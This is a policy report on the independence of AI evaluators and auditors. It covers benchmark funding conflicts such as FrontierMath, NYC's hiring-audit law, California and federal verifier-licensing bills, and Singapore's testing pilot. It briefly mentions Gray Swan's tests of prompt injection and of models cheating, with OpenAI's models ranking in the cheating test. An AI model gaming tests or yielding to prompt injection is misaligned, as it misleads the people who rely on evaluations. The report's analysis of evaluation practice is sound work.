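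The pilot also relies partly on industry donations. NVIDIA pledged $30 million in computing and support, Microsoft $20 million in credits, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits for using its models. An academic who tests an OpenAI model with these credits is relying on the company's donation, though the public scheme decides who receives the credits. Britain has paid for more of its own equipment, including the £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025. A public supercomputer helps most with open-weight models, because a researcher can't run GPT-6.2 or Claude on it without a copy from the developer.

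### Who pays for a test and who sees the answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians did not know this when they contributed.

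Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open, and began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the material, but a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of its model that does best on similar problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That version differed from the one OpenAI had announced and used less computing power, and Epoch had also changed the set of problems, so the lower score does not prove that OpenAI had an unfair advantage.

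OpenAI's money also paid for problems that might not otherwise exist, and other companies' models have since been tested on them. A better agreement would have required that the mathematicians be told who was paying, kept a large share of the solutions from OpenAI, and put the promise not to train on the problems in writing.

Gray Swan has a different conflict of interest. It funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst in the test of prompt injection. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and NVIDIA's poor result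 is some evidence of independence. But outsiders can't rerun the test because its items are private.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and about the science. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Gray Swan's public tracker is not an evaluation of this kind, but the company's private sales to developers would make the condition on other business hard to meet. Gray Swan could have the tracker's results checked without publishing the test by letting a university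 or public laboratory run the private scenarios on a few of the same models.

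## Outside auditors, from New York's hiring law to licensing proposals

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an outside auditor check it for bias every year. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study, describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The study found few published audits, and a state review later found serious faults in the city's enforcement. Several American legislators now want the government to license private auditors for much more capable AI systems.

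### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that screens job candidates, or employees for promotion, in New York City. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it applies only to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment.

The city's rules interpret that last condition narrowly. They cover software only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors, including a recruiter's opinion. The law applies, for example, to an employer that uses a program to rank 500 applicants and rejects the bottom 400 without further review. It does not apply if a recruiter treats the ranking as one of several factors and gives it no extra weight, even though a low rank may still keep someone from getting the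 job.

Before using the software, the employer must obtain an independent audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The employer chooses the auditor, or a software vendor can commission one audit for many customers. The auditor can accept a fee from the employer or the vendor, but must not have a financial stake in either or have helped to develop or use the software. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, puts the penalties at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

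The rules specify a calculation, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors still decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The impact ratio and what it misses

The audit's main result is the impact ratio. The auditor divides the share of one group's applicants that the software selects by the share for the group with the highest rate. These invented figures show the calculation for one employer:

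| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 500 | 135 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black | 400 | 84 | 21% | 0.70 |
| Native American | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.67 |

Auditors make the same calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

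Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, so the 0.70 for Black applicants should worry this employer. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the result and keep using the software. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws, which gives the employer a reason not to publish it.

The ratio means little for very small groups. If the software had selected one more Native American applicant, the group's ratio would have risen from 0.67 to 1.00. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is sensible for a group of ten people, but in a vendor's records of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000.

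Combining data from different jobs can hide a problem that affects every one of them. Suppose an employer uses the same software to fill two kinds of job:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 160 of 800 (20%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 0.96 |

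Women do much worse than men in both jobs, but the combined ratio looks almost equal because more women applied for the job that is easier to get. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the distinction between positions. The guidance lets a vendor supply records from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them. The paper recommends measuring each position separately, as existing employment standards do.

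The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Software that scores video interviews could reject most people with a speech impairment and still get a perfect result. Employers often do not know which applicants have a disability, so an auditor often could not calculate results for them. Testing the software with disabled volunteers would be more practical. Many applicants also decline to state their race. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, lists data reliability and the limited range of groups among the law's problems. Their company, Eticas, sells audits and has automated this one.

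The ratio also does not measure whether the software picks good employees. A program that selected applicants by coin toss would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1.00 in any large sample. To find out whether a score predicts performance, an auditor would have to compare the scores of the people hired with how well they later did the job. Local Law 144 does not require this.

### How many employers complied

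For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents, searching as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent).

These counts do not give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used software that the law covers. If 20 did, 90 percent of them published an audit, but if 200 did, the share falls to 9 percent. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such software, may have decided that its recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply, or may be breaking the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

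The uncertainty arises because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and does not have to tell the city or the public what it decided. New York could reduce the uncertainty by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims the law does not apply, why. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to register the exemptions they claim.

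In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. Even a good helpline would probably receive few complaints, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision.

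*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff also examined 32 companies that the department had reviewed, and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. Two reviews of the same companies should not differ this much, so the department's earlier finding of near-total compliance deserves little trust. But the 17 are only potential violations, and a sample of 32 companies cannot establish how common violations are across the city.

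The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper expects employers to face stricter enforcement. Better complaint handling and more inspections would help, but the department would still have to prove how much weight a recruiter gave to a ranking. A broader definition that covers any software that scores or ranks applicants would be much easier to enforce.

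### The argument for regulatory markets

Local Law 144 lets almost anyone sufficiently independent act as an auditor. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious system in which governments license private regulators and AI companies must buy their services. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to develop the best ways of achieving them. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence.

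Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack democratic legitimacy. They expect competition among private regulators to draw money and skilled people into oversight, while elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Clark's company would be a customer of these regulators, so it has an interest in how the market works.

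The proposal depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. For driverless cars, the government could set a maximum number of injuries per million miles and compare the records of the companies that each regulator oversees. There is no comparable record for catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. That would require much of the expertise that the government lacks, and this lack of expertise motivated the proposal in the first place.

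### California's voluntary scheme

California's SB 813 originally offered companies civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version offered weaker protection, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over an injury, the court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

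Legislators removed that presumption too. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not require companies to hire an auditor to develop or use AI in California. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, which can be companies, nonprofits or universities. It must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers that mislead the agency, have serious conflicts of interest or do poor work. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

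The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses but forbids payment that depends on the result. This rule prevents a company from paying a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a different verifier the year after a bad one.

In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group, warned that this wording could push companies to buy audits defensively, since a court might hold the absence of one against them. It wanted the law to bar courts from doing so. BSA also objected that a verifier needs no minimum experience or outside accreditation. This objection is serious because a state designation could make an inexperienced auditor look reliable, though the agency can still fix this in its criteria.

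California has repeatedly considered mandatory AI audits and dropped them. An early version of SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, would have required one every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis, lists several other bills that lost similar requirements. It quotes business groups that called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Legislators hesitate to require audits when so few people can perform them, but few will enter the profession until someone requires audits. The bill itself tries to solve this problem by setting up the profession first.

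Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, that requires audits straight away. Developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party each year to check compliance. The auditor gets access to the necessary materials, and the developer publishes a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US centre that tests frontier models, would license private verifiers. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. The verifier would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough, then report to the centre.

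The centre could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would let the centre charge verifiers and developers fees to recover its costs.

The draft gives verifiers, instead of developers, immunity from lawsuits over losses caused by models the verifiers have audited. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work because one claim could bankrupt it. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives verifiers a reason to be careful, and the draft would remove that threat. Limiting immunity to honest mistakes would keep some of the incentive to be careful.

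In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce to license verifiers. It would require a yearly compliance audit of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. Only those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The developer would choose the verifier, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

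The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill explains that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

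The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of simply paying the centre to run tests. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a powerful model safe, and the author thinks competing organisations would work this out faster. That is a reasonable argument for having several evaluators, but it does not explain why the company being tested should choose its own.

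| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can bar the auditor | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | No licence to revoke | None |
| SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide a case |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | CAISI | Immunity for the verifier |
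| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | Trahan's summary lists none |

The choice of verifier matters more when the standard is vague. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Honest experts could easily disagree about that, and a developer would have a strong incentive to hire a more optimistic one.

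### Singapore's matching scheme

Singapore has tried to build a market for AI testing without requiring anyone to buy a test. In February 2025, the government's media and technology agency, IMDA, and its nonprofit subsidiary launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

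The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* counts more than 100 participants in ten industries. The organisers published 17 case studies that May.

The pilot tested complete applications instead of the models inside them. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors from its application than a shop can from its customer service chatbot, even if both use the same model. An application can also fail in more places than the model alone, because an organisation connects the model to its own records and software. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, the model may have misread the right document or the search software may have supplied the wrong one. Testers therefore sometimes had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its answers.

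Participants in a Singapore AI testing initiative found that suitable test data rarely existed, so they often had to create it. Language models could help grade large numbers of answers, but people had to check the grading. Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This work makes good testing expensive, even when a law requires it.

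The government used these lessons in a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covers: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. On 7 July 2025, IMDA and the foundation launched a permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

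When a third party pairs companies with testers, it is harder for a company to shop around for a lenient one. But the testing firms in Singapore still hope to win business from the companies they meet, and deployers that volunteer are probably more careful than most. The pilot provides good evidence about how to test an application, but little about how testers would behave if a bad result could keep a product off the market.

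### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it, and the same is true of the EU's notified bodies. Evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Gujarat required many factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They randomly picked about half the factories for a new system with four changes:

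- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers that would cause no trouble.

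The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses them, how they earn their fee and whether anyone checks their work. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Central payment alone might have achieved much less, since a company can influence auditors without paying them. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents but still worried about losing future invitations.

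Lenient AI audits are harder to detect than lenient pollution audits, so the auditor's incentives matter more. An engineer can catch a false pollution report by measuring the chimney's emissions again, but no instrument can settle a disagreement between two evaluators about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The impact ratio in a New York hiring audit is closer to the pollution case, because a second auditor with the same records can repeat the calculation.

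### Remedies and their costs

In a June 2026 framework quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. Suppose ten developers each needed two assessments a year, at $3 million per assessment. The fund would need $60 million a year, or $6 million from each developer. A company at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so $6 million would be less than 0.2 percent of its AI spending. Congress could collect the money through the fees that the Great American AI Act draft already allows.

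Assigning verifiers to developers, instead of letting developers choose them, would cost little money but would require enough qualified verifiers. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and some of those specialise in biology or cybersecurity. A regulator could still pick from a short list for each subject and change the verifier every few years. Each new verifier would need time to learn the developer's systems, which would mean extra work for both.

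To repeat verifiers' assessments, the government would need its own testers. If it repeated one in five at random, a verifier that hid a serious problem in one assessment would have a 20 percent chance of having that assessment checked, and a verifier that did so in six would have a 74 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. Only a few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold, so the government could repeat a larger share. The government would also need the same access to the models as the verifiers, and some assurance that its own results were free of political pressure.

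The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. Verifiers must disclose their funding and demonstrate independence from the AI industry. For the yearly compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. Congress would get an annual report on whether verifiers remain independent. Rules this strict could exclude some of the most experienced people, as could the European Commission's rules for its evaluators.

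A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make important warnings harder to find. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring verifiers to rank problems by severity and state what evidence would change their minds.

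Publication is the least expensive way to hold evaluators accountable. Anthropic's framework would let them publish their disagreements with a developer, except for confidential information. Other experts could then criticise weak assessments, and evaluators would have a reputation to protect with people other than their clients. New York's hiring law also requires publication, but it has had limited effect because employers can decide that it does not cover them. A federal law that identifies developers by their spending and revenue would give those developers less room to exempt themselves.
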